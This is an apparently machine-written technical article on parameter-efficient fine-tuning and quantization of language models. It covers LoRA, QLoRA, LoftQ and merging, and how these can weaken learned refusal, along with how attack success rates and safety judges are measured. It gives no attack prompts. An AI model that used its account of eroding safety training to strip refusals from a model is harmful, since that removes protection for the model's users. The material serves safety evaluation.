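# Parameter-efficient fine-tuning and the loss of safety behaviour in quantized language models

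## Basic terms of fine-tuning, quantization and safety testing

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) methods adapt a large language model to a new task by training a small number of parameters while the original ones stay fixed. Quantization shrinks a model by rounding its parameters to a coarse set of values, so that each takes up four or eight bits of memory instead of sixteen. People with modest hardware often combine the two, because a quantized model leaves room on a single graphics card for the parameters they want to train. Developers judge both steps mainly by whether the model remains useful. Researchers have also studied whether it still refuses harmful requests, and so far they have reached different answers.

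### Weights, fine-tuning and safety training

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Most of the computation is multiplication and addition. Each layer takes a list of numbers that represents the text so far, multiplies it by large tables of other numbers, and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers in the tables are the weights, which make up nearly all of a model's parameters. The numbers passed between layers are the activations. Unlike the weights, they change with every prompt.

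In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve those predictions. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or decline them. In the second stage, the developer trains it on example conversations and on human preferences between replies, which teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The part of this stage that deals with harmful requests is called safety training.

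Refusal is therefore a learned behaviour. The model has no separate rule that enforces it. The same weights produce both recipes and refusals, so anything that alters the weights can alter refusal too. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the finished model further on new data, such as medical questions or customer-service dialogues. PEFT usually trains less than 1% of the parameters, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). The best-known PEFT method, LoRA, adds a pair of thin trainable matrices beside each weight matrix it adapts. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces the error on the new examples, and its objective has no term that rewards preserving old refusals. Several studies that Vishnubhotla and colleagues review found weaker refusal even after benign fine-tuning, which uses data with no harmful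 content.

### Rounding five weights to four bits

Quantization saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits, which also alters the weights. Four bits can encode only 16 different values, compared with up to 65,536 for sixteen bits. The usual method, given in full in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), divides each weight w by a shared step size s, rounds the result to the nearest integer q, and clips q to the available range, which is −8 to 7 for signed 4-bit integers. When the program uses the weight again, it restores it as s × q, with a rounding error of w − s × q.

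For example, five weights might be 0.62, −0.35, 0.08, −0.91 and 0.27. The largest absolute value is 0.91, and dividing it by 7 gives a quantization step of 0.13.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.13 | Stored integer | Restored weight | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 4.77 | 5 | 0.65 | −0.03 |
| −0.35 | −2.69 | −3 | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| 0.08 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| −0.91 | −7.00 | −7 | −0.91 | 0.00 |
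| 0.27 | 2.08 | 2 | 0.26 | +0.01 |

Each error is at most half a step, 0.065, but small weights change most in proportion to their size. The weight 0.08, for example, grows by more than half. The errors also partly cancel. If all five inputs to these weights equal 1, the original weights sum to −0.29 and the restored ones to −0.26.

Because the weights share a scale, one outlier can make the rest less precise. If an outlier of −3.64 replaces −0.91, the step becomes 0.52, so 0.62 and 0.27 both round to 0.52 and 0.08 rounds to zero. Quantization software limits this damage by giving each small group of weights its own scale. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested the default 4-bit format, which has 64 weights per group and uses 4.5 bits per weight once the stored scales and offsets are included. Groups of 32 use 5 bits per weight.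 Some formats also space their sixteen values unevenly, with more of them near zero, where most weights lie.

Post-training quantization (PTQ) applies this rounding to a finished model, with little or no further training. Some PTQ methods first run a small calibration dataset through the model to find out which weights matter most. Quantization-aware training (QAT) builds the rounding into training. As Song and colleagues describe it, the program keeps a full-precision master copy of the weights but computes each prediction with their rounded versions, so that the model learns under the conditions in which it will later run. In the example above, a training step that moves the first weight from 0.62 to 0.60 leaves its rounded value at 0.65. The master copy keeps the change, however, and once further steps push the weight below 0.585, the rounded value drops to 0.52.

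Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would leave the training algorithm without a signal. QAT methods commonly avoid this by ignoring the rounding step when they compute the corrections, a technique known as the straight-through estimator. QAT takes data and computing time that PTQ avoids, as *D²Quant* (2026) points out, and PTQ is the more popular choice for large models.

A developer can also round the activations. Weight-only quantization saves memory, while rounding both weights and activations lets the hardware multiply integers by integers, which is faster. Activations are harder to round well because they vary with the input and from token to token, as *PhaseQuant* (2026) explains, whereas weights are fixed and can be analysed in advance. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested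 a common 8-bit method that rounds activations and found that 0.8 to 6.4% of a model's multiple-choice answers changed when they rearranged only which questions the model processed together. With a 4-bit method that rounds only weights, at most 0.4% of answers changed.

### Scoring safety

Researchers test a model's safety behaviour by sending it a fixed set of harmful requests and having a judge label each reply. AdvBench, a set often used in this literature, contains 520 short instructions on topics such as cybercrime, threats and dangerous advice. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that the judge labels as fulfilled. The word "attack" comes from work on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a refusal, but many of the relevant tests send the harmful request unmodified.

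Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function J that takes a prompt P and a reply R and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Over n prompts,

ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n.

J is distinct from the ideal criterion, which is the verdict an expert would reach under a precise definition of undesirable behaviour. Claims about safety concern the ideal criterion, but the researcher has access only to J.

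The judge may be a person, a list of phrases such as "I cannot", a trained classifier, or a general language model with written instructions. These judges vary widely in quality. Abbas and colleagues had two people label 90 replies to AdvBench requests and compared automated judges with the agreed labels. A typical keyword detector found only 33% of the refusals. It missed refusals that spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe or began with a long preamble. The sample included extra cases of these two faults, so the figure overstates the problem; outside these cases, the detector found 60%. A repaired version found 80%, and WildGuard, a trained classifier, found 95% of those it judged. The human labels are also uncertain, since the two annotators' agreement before they settled their differences was 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

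A judge with a constant error rate distorts a comparison of refusal rates only to a limited extent. Suppose a model's true refusal rate falls from 80% to 70%, and the judge detects 90% of refusals throughout, with no false alarms. The measured rate falls from 72% to 63%, a loss of nine points instead of ten. The comparison becomes misleading when the judge's error rate changes along with the model. Suppose quantization leaves the true refusal rate at 80% but makes the wording of refusals less standard, so that the judge detects 90% of them instead of 95%. The measured rate then drops from 76% to 72%, even though the model refuses as often as before.

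Fine-tuning can produce the same kind of artefact. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions and found that some then replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

Refusal and harmlessness are also separate measures. A model may decline to give instructions but explain the dangers, which counts as compliance under some definitions and as a safe answer under others. It may also agree to help and then write something useless. Using the repaired keyword detector, Abbas and colleagues recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals in their 4-bit models. After calibrating against the human labels, they estimated that 2.6 of those points were harmful compliance and about 1.0 were replies that neither refused nor did harm, with the rest due to detector error. That estimate assumes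 that quantization does not change the true rate of harm among replies the automated judges classify alike. Their sample was too small to check this properly.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and the judge measures it validly in both cases. The number of attempts per request changes the quantity being estimated. A model that complies with a harmful request on 5% of tries has an ASR of 5% if the researcher asks once per request, but about 92% if the researcher asks 50 independent times and counts any compliance as a success.

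### What 300 prompts can show

If a model fulfils 30 of 300 harmful requests, its ASR is 10%; if its quantized copy fulfils 39, the copy's ASR is 13%. The 300 requests are a sample of those the test could have used, and another 300 would have given somewhat different rates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a yes/no score p on n questions as √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.7 points for the original and 1.9 for the copy. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the summed squares, 2.6 points, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The interval for the 3-point rise is therefore about −2 to +8 points, so the copy could be worse than the original or slightly better.

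The noise is even larger near an attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, where two models tested on 300 prompts need to differ by about 8 percentage points before the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

Testing both models on the same prompts helps if the analysis uses the pairing. The width of the interval then depends on how many individual labels changed. Totals of 30 and 39 could result from 10 requests changing from refused to fulfilled and 1 changing the other way. In that case, the interval narrows to roughly +1 to +5 percentage points, and the rise is probably real. The same totals could also result from 21 changes one way and 12 the other, which gives an interval of about −1 to +7. Readers cannot distinguish these cases if a report gives only the two rates.

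Labels often change even when the model has barely changed. Kaya found that rounding to 8 bits, which barely affects a model's predictions, changed the judged label on 3 to 10% of prompts while the overall rate stayed about the same. Models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different reply when repeated. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated replies to the same questions reduces only the prediction noise.

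### The concern and the four conditions that test it

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Q-resafe* that PEFT methods mainly serve utility and may make quantized models less safe. They start from the finding that even slight fine-tuning can weaken refusal. They reason that quantization should also put safety at risk because it changes the weights more than slight fine-tuning does, and that the methods for limiting its damage aim to preserve usefulness. This argument makes the concern plausible but does not settle it, because the effect of a change in the weights depends on its direction as well as its size.

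A proper test of whether fine-tuning weakens safety behaviour more in a quantized model than in the full-precision original needs four versions of the model. These are the full-precision and quantized models, each with and without fine-tuning on the same data. The attack success rates (ASRs) below are invented.

| | Untouched | Fine-tuned | Rise from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
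| Quantized, if the losses add up | 5% | 13% | 8 points |
| Quantized, if they interact | 5% | 25% | 20 points |

Quantization alone causes a loss of 3 points in both scenarios. In the scenario where the losses add up, fine-tuning causes a loss of 8 points whether or not the model is quantized, so a developer could predict the combined result from two separate tests. In the other scenario, fine-tuning causes a loss of 20 points on the quantized model but only 8 on the unquantized one. The interaction is the difference between these losses, (25 − 5) − (10 − 2) = 12 points, which separate tests would have missed.

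Rises from 2% to 10% and from 5% to 25% are both fivefold, so comparing ratios would show no interaction in these numbers. Percentage points are the better scale for judging harm in use because they measure the extra harmful replies per hundred requests.

An interaction is also harder to detect than a simple difference because it combines the noise of four rates. With 300 prompts and the last scenario's numbers, the 95% interval extends about 6.6 percentage points either side of the estimate, unless pairing narrows it. At that width, an interaction of 12 points would be distinguishable from noise, but not one of 5 points.

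Developers can fine-tune and quantize a model in either order. Some fine-tune at full precision and round the weights afterwards. Others, including users of QLoRA, round first and train an adapter on top. The training can respond to the rounding error only when rounding comes first.

Many studies lack one of the four versions. Chen and colleagues mainly compare fine-tuned, quantized models with an unmodified 16-bit model. In the invented table, the gap between those two versions would be 11 points if the losses add up and 23 if they interact. Without the fine-tuned full-precision model, nobody could tell how much of either gap fine-tuning alone caused.

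## How a few parameters are trained on a quantized model

Training a weight takes more memory than storing it. For every weight it adjusts, the training program also stores a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the correction that would reduce the current error. The widely used Adam algorithm adds two running averages computed from past gradients. Frozen weights need none of this extra memory. They also never have to record tiny corrections, which a 4-bit weight could not represent because it can take only sixteen values. PEFT and quantization therefore work well together, with the frozen weights stored at four bits each and a few new parameters trained at sixteen. Problems arise if a developer later wants to merge the trained parameters into the 4-bit weights.

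### LoRA

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, supposed that the change a weight matrix needs for a new task is much simpler than the matrix itself. Their measure of simplicity was rank, the number of independent rows from which scaling and adding can produce all the others. Any matrix of rank r with d rows and k columns is the product of a tall, thin matrix B (d rows, r columns) and a short, wide matrix A (r rows, k columns). LoRA freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains only B and A. For an input x, the layer then computes

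h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx,

where α is a constant that the developer chooses. In the added term, A condenses the k input numbers to r numbers, B expands those to the d numbers of the output, and α/r sets how strongly the result counts.

With r = 1, for instance, A might be the row (0.01, 0.03, −0.02) and B the column (1, −2, 0.5). The three rows of BA are then A, −2A and 0.5A. Six trained numbers determine nine changes to the weights, and none of the nine can change without changing another.

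The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 entries each, so LoRA trains 131,072 values, 0.78% as many. Hu and colleagues found that a rank as low as one or two was enough for some tasks on GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288.

Training begins with random values in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the first prediction is identical to the original model's. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient of each contains the other as a factor. With only B at zero, the first step changes B, and A starts to change at the second step. Dividing α by r keeps the size of the added term roughly stable when a developer tries a different rank, so the learning rate doesn't have to be retuned.

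The rank limits the number of directions in which the layer's output can change, while the entries of A and B and the factor α/r determine how far it moves along them, so a low-rank update can still be large. The formula does not constrain those directions to avoid the ones that refusal depends on, although some later variants of LoRA add such a constraint.

After training, a developer can merge the adapter into the model by computing W₀ + (α/r)BA once and storing the result as an ordinary weight matrix. The merged model runs as fast as the original, and subtracting (α/r)BA restores W₀ for use with another adapter.

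### IA3 and learned prompts

IA3 trains even fewer values than LoRA. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, designed it to rescale activations that the model already computes. In the attention part of a layer, each token has a query, a key and a value. The model compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens to decide how much of each value to take in. A feed-forward network then processes every token separately. IA3 multiplies the keys, the values and the inner activations of the feed-forward network by three trained vectors, one entry per activation. With the queries, keys and values collected in matrices Q, K and V, attention becomes

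softmax(Q(l_k ⊙ Kᵀ)/√d_k)(l_v ⊙ V),

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, d_k is the length of a key, and softmax turns the comparison scores into shares that add up to 1. The third vector, l_ff, rescales the feed-forward activations in the same way.

All three vectors start as ones, which leaves the model unchanged. Raising an entry to 1.2 amplifies its activation by a fifth, and lowering it to 0 switches the activation off. IA3's vectors cannot combine several activations into a new one, as LoRA's matrices can, but they are just as easy to merge into the weights. This is because l ⊙ Wx equals (l ⊙ W)x, where l ⊙ W multiplies each row of W by its entry in l.

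Prompt tuning trains part of the input without changing the model's weights or layers. Before the first layer processes text, the model converts each token into a vector called an embedding. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, placed a few extra vectors in front of the embedded text and trained only those. The vectors need not match any real word, so training can find prompts that nobody could type. In their 11-billion-parameter model, whose embeddings have 4,096 entries, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 parameters. The method worked poorly on small models and matched full fine-tuning only at the largest size they tried. The added vectors also take up part of the input length.

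P-tuning, from Liu, Zheng and colleagues' *GPT Understands, Too* (2021), places trained vectors at several points in a template instead of only at the front. In a test of factual recall, three vectors came before the subject of the question, three between the subject and the answer, and, for some models, three more at the end. A small neural network produces the vectors during training so that they depend on one another, and the developer discards it afterwards, keeping only the finished vectors. The original paper kept the model frozen in the factual-recall test but also trained its weights on the language-understanding tasks, so the results on those tasks do not describe P-tuning as a pure PEFT method. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues tested the safety of all four methods in *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) and used P-tuning with the original weights frozen.

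The methods differ widely in how many values they train. The figures below are for a hypothetical model of about 6.4 billion weights, with 32 layers, activations of 4,096 numbers and feed-forward activations of 16,384.

| Method | What it trains | Trained values | Share of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16, on four attention matrices per layer | Two thin matrices beside each weight matrix | 16,777,216 | 0.26% |
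| IA3 | Three rescaling vectors per layer | 786,432 | 0.012% |
| Prompt tuning, 100 vectors | Vectors in front of the input | 409,600 | 0.006% |
| P-tuning, 100 vectors | Vectors placed within the input | 409,600, plus the small network during training | 0.006%, plus the network |

The number of trained parameters is a poor guide to how a method can affect refusal. Prompt tuning changes none of the model's weights, so if the model refuses less afterwards, the cause must be how those weights respond to the new input. If we judged danger by how much the weights changed, we would rate prompt tuning harmless even if it reduced refusal.

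### QLoRA

In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) rounded base models to four bits, then trained LoRA adapters on them. Their method combines a new 4-bit format, a second round of quantization and a way to handle peaks in memory use.

The 4-bit NormalFloat format, or NF4, is designed for trained weights, which roughly follow a bell curve around zero. Dettmers and colleagues computed its sixteen values from the quantiles of the normal distribution, the points that divide it into equal shares, so that each value would receive about the same number of weights from an ideal bell curve. They treated the negative and positive halves separately to include an exact zero, then rescaled the values to run from −1 to 1. To three decimals, the values are −1, −0.696, −0.525, −0.395, −0.284, −0.185, −0.091, 0, 0.080, 0.161, 0.246, 0.338, 0.441, 0.563, 0.723 and 1. Neighbouring values are less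 than 0.1 apart around zero and about 0.3 apart at the ends.

To quantize a matrix, the program splits it into blocks of 64 weights and divides the weights in each block by the block's largest absolute value. It then rounds each result to the nearest NF4 value and stores that value's 4-bit index, along with one scale per block. Treating the five weights from the earlier rounding example as one block gives the following results.

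| Original weight | Divided by 0.91 | Nearest NF4 value | Restored weight | Error with NF4 | Error with even steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.681 | 0.723 | 0.658 | −0.038 | −0.03 |
| −0.35 | −0.385 | −0.395 | −0.359 | +0.009 | +0.04 |
| 0.08 | 0.088 | 0.080 | 0.072 | +0.008 | −0.05 |
| −0.91 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −0.910 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 0.27 | 0.297 | 0.338 | 0.308 | −0.038 | +0.01 |

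The smallest weight's error shrinks the most, from 0.05 to 0.008. The error for the weight 0.27 grows because 0.27 lies almost midway between two grid values.

Double quantization reduces the memory needed to store the scales. A 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight. QLoRA rounds these scales to eight bits, in groups of 256, and keeps one 32-bit constant for each group. This reduces the overhead to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight.

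When a long text briefly needs more memory than the graphics card has, a paged optimizer moves Adam's running averages to the computer's main memory and brings them back for the next update. This does not affect what the model learns.

Four bits is only the storage format. Each time a layer runs, the program looks up the NF4 values, multiplies them by their scales, and obtains a temporary 16-bit matrix Ŵ. The layer computes

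h = Ŵx + (α/r)BAx,

which is the LoRA formula with the rounded matrix in place of the original. Suppose that g is the gradient of the error with respect to h. The rules of calculus then give three further gradients:

- for B, (α/r)g(Ax)ᵀ
- for A, (α/r)Bᵀgxᵀ
- for the input x, (Ŵ + (α/r)BA)ᵀg

The program uses the gradients for B and A to update the adapter. It passes the gradient for x back to the previous layer, where the same calculation repeats. This is how gradients pass through the frozen 4-bit weights. Ŵ stays fixed in this calculation, and the program never computes a correction for it, so it does not matter that the rounding function has no useful slope.

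For their chat models, Dettmers and colleagues used rank 64 and α = 16, which scaled the adapter's output to a quarter of its raw size. They also attached adapters to every linear layer. In their tests, this matched full fine-tuning, while the then-common practice of adapting only the query and value matrices of attention did not.

### Why QLoRA is not quantization-aware training in the strict sense

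Chen and colleagues list QLoRA as a form of QAT in their safety tests. This is partly justified, because every prediction during QLoRA training uses the rounded base model, so the adapter can learn to offset rounding errors that hurt performance on the training data. But QAT proper keeps rounding the weights it is training, whereas QLoRA finishes rounding before training starts and never rounds the parameters it trains. QLoRA therefore produces a model with ordinary post-training quantization and a 16-bit adapter attached.

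*LLM-QAT* (2023), the other method that Chen and colleagues place under QAT, fits the strict definition. All the weights can change during training, and the program rounds them in each forward pass. It also rounds the activations that enter the linear layers and, optionally, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. The model generates its own training text token by token, because a narrow training set could damage its existing abilities and nobody outside the original developer can easily recreate the pretraining data. In the paper's comparison, this generated text worked better than subsets of the original pretraining data.

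LLM-QAT and QLoRA therefore differ in how many parameters they train, whether they round those parameters, and whether they round activations. Any of these differences could cause a gap in their attack success rates, so the gap alone does not show that training fewer parameters is worse for safety.

### LoftQ and the starting point of training

Standard LoRA starts from the original model, because BA is zero. QLoRA also starts with BA at zero, but on top of rounded weights, so its starting point already contains the full rounding error W − Ŵ. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *LoftQ*, use the adapter to cancel part of that error before training begins. They look for a quantized matrix and a pair of thin matrices that together come as close as possible to the original:

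minimise ‖W − Ŵ − BA‖,

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

The method alternates between quantizing the weights and fitting BA to the error that quantization leaves. It first quantizes W, which gives the same Ŵ as QLoRA, and computes the error W − Ŵ. Singular value decomposition then finds the product of rank r that best approximates this error, which becomes the initial BA. In the next round, the method quantizes W − BA instead of W, computes the new error, and updates BA. One round helps, and more rounds bring the starting point closer to W. The developer then trains the adapter as usual.

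The adapter can remove only part of the error, because rounding changes each weight separately and a rank-16 matrix cannot reproduce 16 million separate changes. The correction mattered most at two bits, where QLoRA failed to train at all on some tasks. At four bits, both methods came close to full fine-tuning on the simpler language-understanding tests.

LoftQ complicates the four-way comparison of models that a safety test needs. Its quantized matrix is meant to be used with the initial adapter, so the "quantized but not fine-tuned" model should include that adapter. A tester who removed it would be measuring a model that was not the starting point for training.

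### How an update can vanish in merging

Many serving programs can keep a QLoRA adapter separate from its base, but this slows the model down. *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a single test run in which generating each token took 24% longer and reading the prompt took 5.6% longer. A merged model is also easier to distribute, as one file in a standard format. But to merge an adapter into a 4-bit base, the program has to restore the weights to higher precision, add the product of the adapter's matrices and round the sum to four bits again.

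The evenly spaced grid from the earlier example shows how rounding can erase an adapter's update. Its step is 0.13, and one of its stored weights is the integer 5, which restores to 0.65. If the adapter adds 0.02, the sum is 0.67. Dividing by 0.13 gives 5.15, which rounds back to 5, so the update is lost. Only an update larger than half a step, 0.065, would change the stored integer.

Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured this loss in a fine-tuned version of Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. They merged the same LoRA adapter into the 16-bit release and a smaller release that stores some matrices in eight bits and others in four. The table gives the size of the change left after rounding, as a share of the size of the adapter's update.

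| Where the adapter was merged | Share of the update's size that remained |
|---|---|
| 16-bit release | 34% |
| Mixed 8-bit and 4-bit release, overall | 7% |
| The 4-bit matrices within that release | 0% |

Even at 16 bits, merging changed only 2.6% of the adapted weights. These had the largest updates relative to their own rounding steps, and each moved by at least one whole step. The change that remained after rounding also pointed in a different direction from the trained update, so merging did not simply produce a weaker version of the same fine-tune. The cosine similarity between the two (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.24 and 0.28 in the 16-bit release and between 0.11 and 0.14 in the 8-bit matrices.

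These losses come from an unusually small update. Sandha and colleagues at Abacus.AI wanted to correct a few habits in coding tasks and deliberately kept the change to the weights tiny. Larger updates lose less when merged at 16 bits. As the update grew during training, the share of its size that remained after merging rose from 7% at step 5 to 38% at step 158.

Merging can also damage ordinary fine-tunes. In their work on Scale-QLoRA, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-bit, 8-billion-parameter Llama model to classify customers' banking questions. Its accuracy was 93.0% with the adapter separate and 55.6% after a simple merge. Other combinations of task and rounding method lost up to 39 points. Methods that try to minimise rounding error did not solve the problem and often made it worse. The base weights already lie on the 4-bit grid, so rounding the sum of the base and a small update to the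 nearest 4-bit matrix usually gives the base again.

Both papers measured these losses on ordinary tasks, but refusal depends on the same weights. A merge that erases the update might restore some of the refusals that fine-tuning weakened, or remove the protection if the adapter was trained to strengthen refusal. The merged file needs its own safety test because a score for the base model with a separate adapter does not carry over to it.

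### Adapters that survive merging

One solution is to round during training. Sandha and colleagues add the adapter to the base at every training step, round the sum to the format of the final release, and compute the error from the rounded weights. The straight-through estimator lets gradients bypass the rounding. Rounding still erases most of the update, but training can now adjust the part that remains. An adapter trained on the same data without this step kept the same share of its update but lost most of its benchmark gain after merging. The adapter trained with rounding improved the 16-bit model by 8.4 points on a test of command-line tasks.

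On a coarse grid, the technique can fail if the learning rate is too low. In one run, Sandha and colleagues used the same learning rate for all formats, and no stored value in the 4-bit matrices had changed when they stopped it at step 105. The adapter had been growing, but not enough to push any weight across a rounding boundary. They responded by scaling the learning rate to the format.

Other methods avoid rounding the weights a second time by training only numbers that the quantized format already stores in higher precision. *QA-LoRA* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) does this with integer formats in which every group of weights has an offset as well as a scale. A restored weight is then s × q + z, where q is the stored integer, s the scale and z the offset. QA-LoRA restricts the adapter so that it adds the same amount to every weight in a group. If that amount is 0.02 for the group of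 five weights stored as 5, −3, 1, −7 and 2, the program raises z by 0.02, and all five restored weights rise by exactly that much while the integers stay the same. Smaller groups let the adapter adjust the weights more finely but require storing more scales and offsets. Xu and colleagues report that this restriction allows the trained adapter to become part of the quantized model without loss of accuracy.

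*Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Compressed Large Language Models via sub-4-bit Integer Quantization* (2023) introduces PEQA, which trains the scales and freezes the integers. If training raises the scale of the example group from 0.13 to 0.14, the restored weights change from 0.65, −0.39, 0.13, −0.91 and 0.26 to 0.70, −0.42, 0.14, −0.98 and 0.28. There is no separate adapter to merge. In its basic form, PEQA has one scale for each row of a weight matrix, so all the weights in a row grow or shrink in proportion. This is the same kind of change as multiplying the row's output by an entry of an IA3 vector.

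Scale-QLoRA extends this idea to newer 4-bit formats, such as NVIDIA's NVFP4, which have no offset for QA-LoRA to adjust. NVFP4 uses one scale for each block of 16 weights, and MXFP4, a related format, uses one for each block of 32. Scale-QLoRA leaves the 4-bit values unchanged and learns a low-rank correction to the table of scales, with B and A matrices as in LoRA. Because these formats store each scale in only eight bits, Scale-QLoRA rounds the corrected scales in every forward pass and trains with the rounded values. It writes those same values into the file when it merges the adapter.

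The scales need to be rounded during training. When Li and colleagues trained with unrounded scales and rounded them only at the merge, accuracy fell by 27.5 points. With rounding during training, the merged model was bit-for-bit identical to the trained one. This holds only if the format stays the same. Merging scales trained for NVFP4 into the coarser scale grid of MXFP4 lowered the score on the banking task by 13 points. Li and colleagues also compared Scale-QLoRA with a LoRA method that rounds all the weights during training. Both preserved accuracy through the merge, and Li and colleagues claimed no advantage for either on that measure. Scale-QLoRA did train faster, and it leaves the 4-bit values unchanged, so several fine-tuned versions can share these values, which make up about 90% of the file.

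### Quantizing before or after fine-tuning

A developer can fine-tune before quantizing by training an adapter on the full-precision model, merging it at 16 bits and applying post-training quantization to the result. The PEQA paper uses this procedure as a baseline, with LoRA for fine-tuning and OPTQ for quantization.

Quantizing a model after fine-tuning makes a small update noisier but keeps it on average, while merging the update into an already quantized model and rounding to the same grid tends to erase it. For example, if 100 full-precision weights are spread evenly between grid points 0.13 apart and fine-tuning adds 0.02 to each, about 15 of them will round to a higher grid point than they would have otherwise. Each of those 15 gains 0.13, so the average change across all 100 is still about 0.02. If the model was quantized before fine-tuning, the 100 weights already sit on grid points.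 Adding 0.02 moves none of them far enough to round to a different point, so the average change is zero.

Developers also train an adapter on the 4-bit model and then add it to the original 16-bit weights. This avoids rounding the merged weights to 4-bit values, but the adapter was trained with different weights. Any part of it that learned to cancel the 4-bit model's rounding errors would be correcting errors that the 16-bit weights don't have.

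The order of quantization and fine-tuning also matters for safety. An adapter trained after quantization can in theory compensate for rounding damage, but only for errors that show up in the fine-tuning data. If rounding has weakened refusal and the data consist of medical questions or customer-service dialogues, no training example will correct the damage. If the data include harmful requests with proper refusals, the same training can restore what was lost. When quantization comes last, rounding is applied to a model whose refusals may already have been weakened by fine-tuning. The same model, data and number of bits can therefore produce different safety behaviour depending on the order, and testing one order does not establish how safe the other is.

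## Memory saved and accuracy lost

Developers accept rounding errors and awkward merges because training a small adapter on a quantized base model takes a fraction of the memory that full fine-tuning needs. Whether they also lose accuracy depends on the task, the settings and the number of bits.

### Memory for a model of 7 billion parameters

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) counts 16 bytes for every parameter trained with Adam: 4 for the parameter itself at 32 bits, 4 for its gradient and 8 for the two running averages. That comes to 112 GB for 7 billion parameters.

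LoRA needs those 16 bytes per parameter only for the adapter. For a 7-billion-parameter model, an adapter 1% as large has 70 million parameters, which take 1.12 GB. The model's frozen weights take 2 bytes each, or 14 GB in total. QLoRA uses the same adapter but stores the frozen weights at about 4.127 bits each, including the quantization scales, which reduces the 14 GB to 3.6 GB.

Training also has to keep activations from the forward pass, because the gradients depend on them. The memory they need depends on how much text the model processes at once. Gradient checkpointing, a common way to save memory, keeps only the activations passed from one layer to the next and recomputes the others when needed. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations between layers, each token then needs 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 262 kB. One sequence of 512 tokens needs 0.13 GB.

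| Item (GB) | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, 16-bit base | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 0 | 14.0 | 3.6 |
| Trained weights | 28.0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradients | 28.0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Adam's averages | 56.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Stored activations, 512 tokens | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Total | 112.1 | 15.3 | 4.9 |

LoRA accounts for 97 of the 107 GB saved, and quantization for the other 10. These totals leave out temporary working memory, and other ways of counting memory give different figures for full fine-tuning. Dettmers and colleagues estimate that full fine-tuning takes more than 780 GB for a 65-billion-parameter model, or 12 bytes per parameter, which would be 84 GB here. QLoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune that larger model to under 48 GB, so it fitted on one professional graphics card.

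Shrinking the adapter further saves almost no memory. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with an adapter 0.2% of the model's size, Dettmers and colleagues counted 26 MB for the adapter and 5,048 MB for the 4-bit base. They could therefore attach adapters to every layer with little extra memory. The base is larger than the 3.6 GB calculated above, probably in part because some of the model, such as the embeddings, stays at higher precision.

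Longer texts and larger batches reduce the percentage saved. Sixteen sequences of 2,048 tokens would add 8.6 GB of stored activations to each column of the table, and QLoRA would then use 44% less memory than LoRA instead of 68% less. Measured savings are also smaller. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA on eight graphics cards reduced peak memory by about 40% compared with full fine-tuning at small batch sizes and about 15% at large ones. *AutoQRA* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 20.50 GB with LoRA and 15.22 GB with QLoRA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, a saving of about a quarter. The model's 4-bit weights take only about 4 GB, so most of the 15.22 GB must be something else.

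A laboratory with many GPUs has less need for either method. Full fine-tuning takes 112 GB, which is 14 GB per GPU when split across eight, slightly less than LoRA needs on a single GPU.

### Training speed

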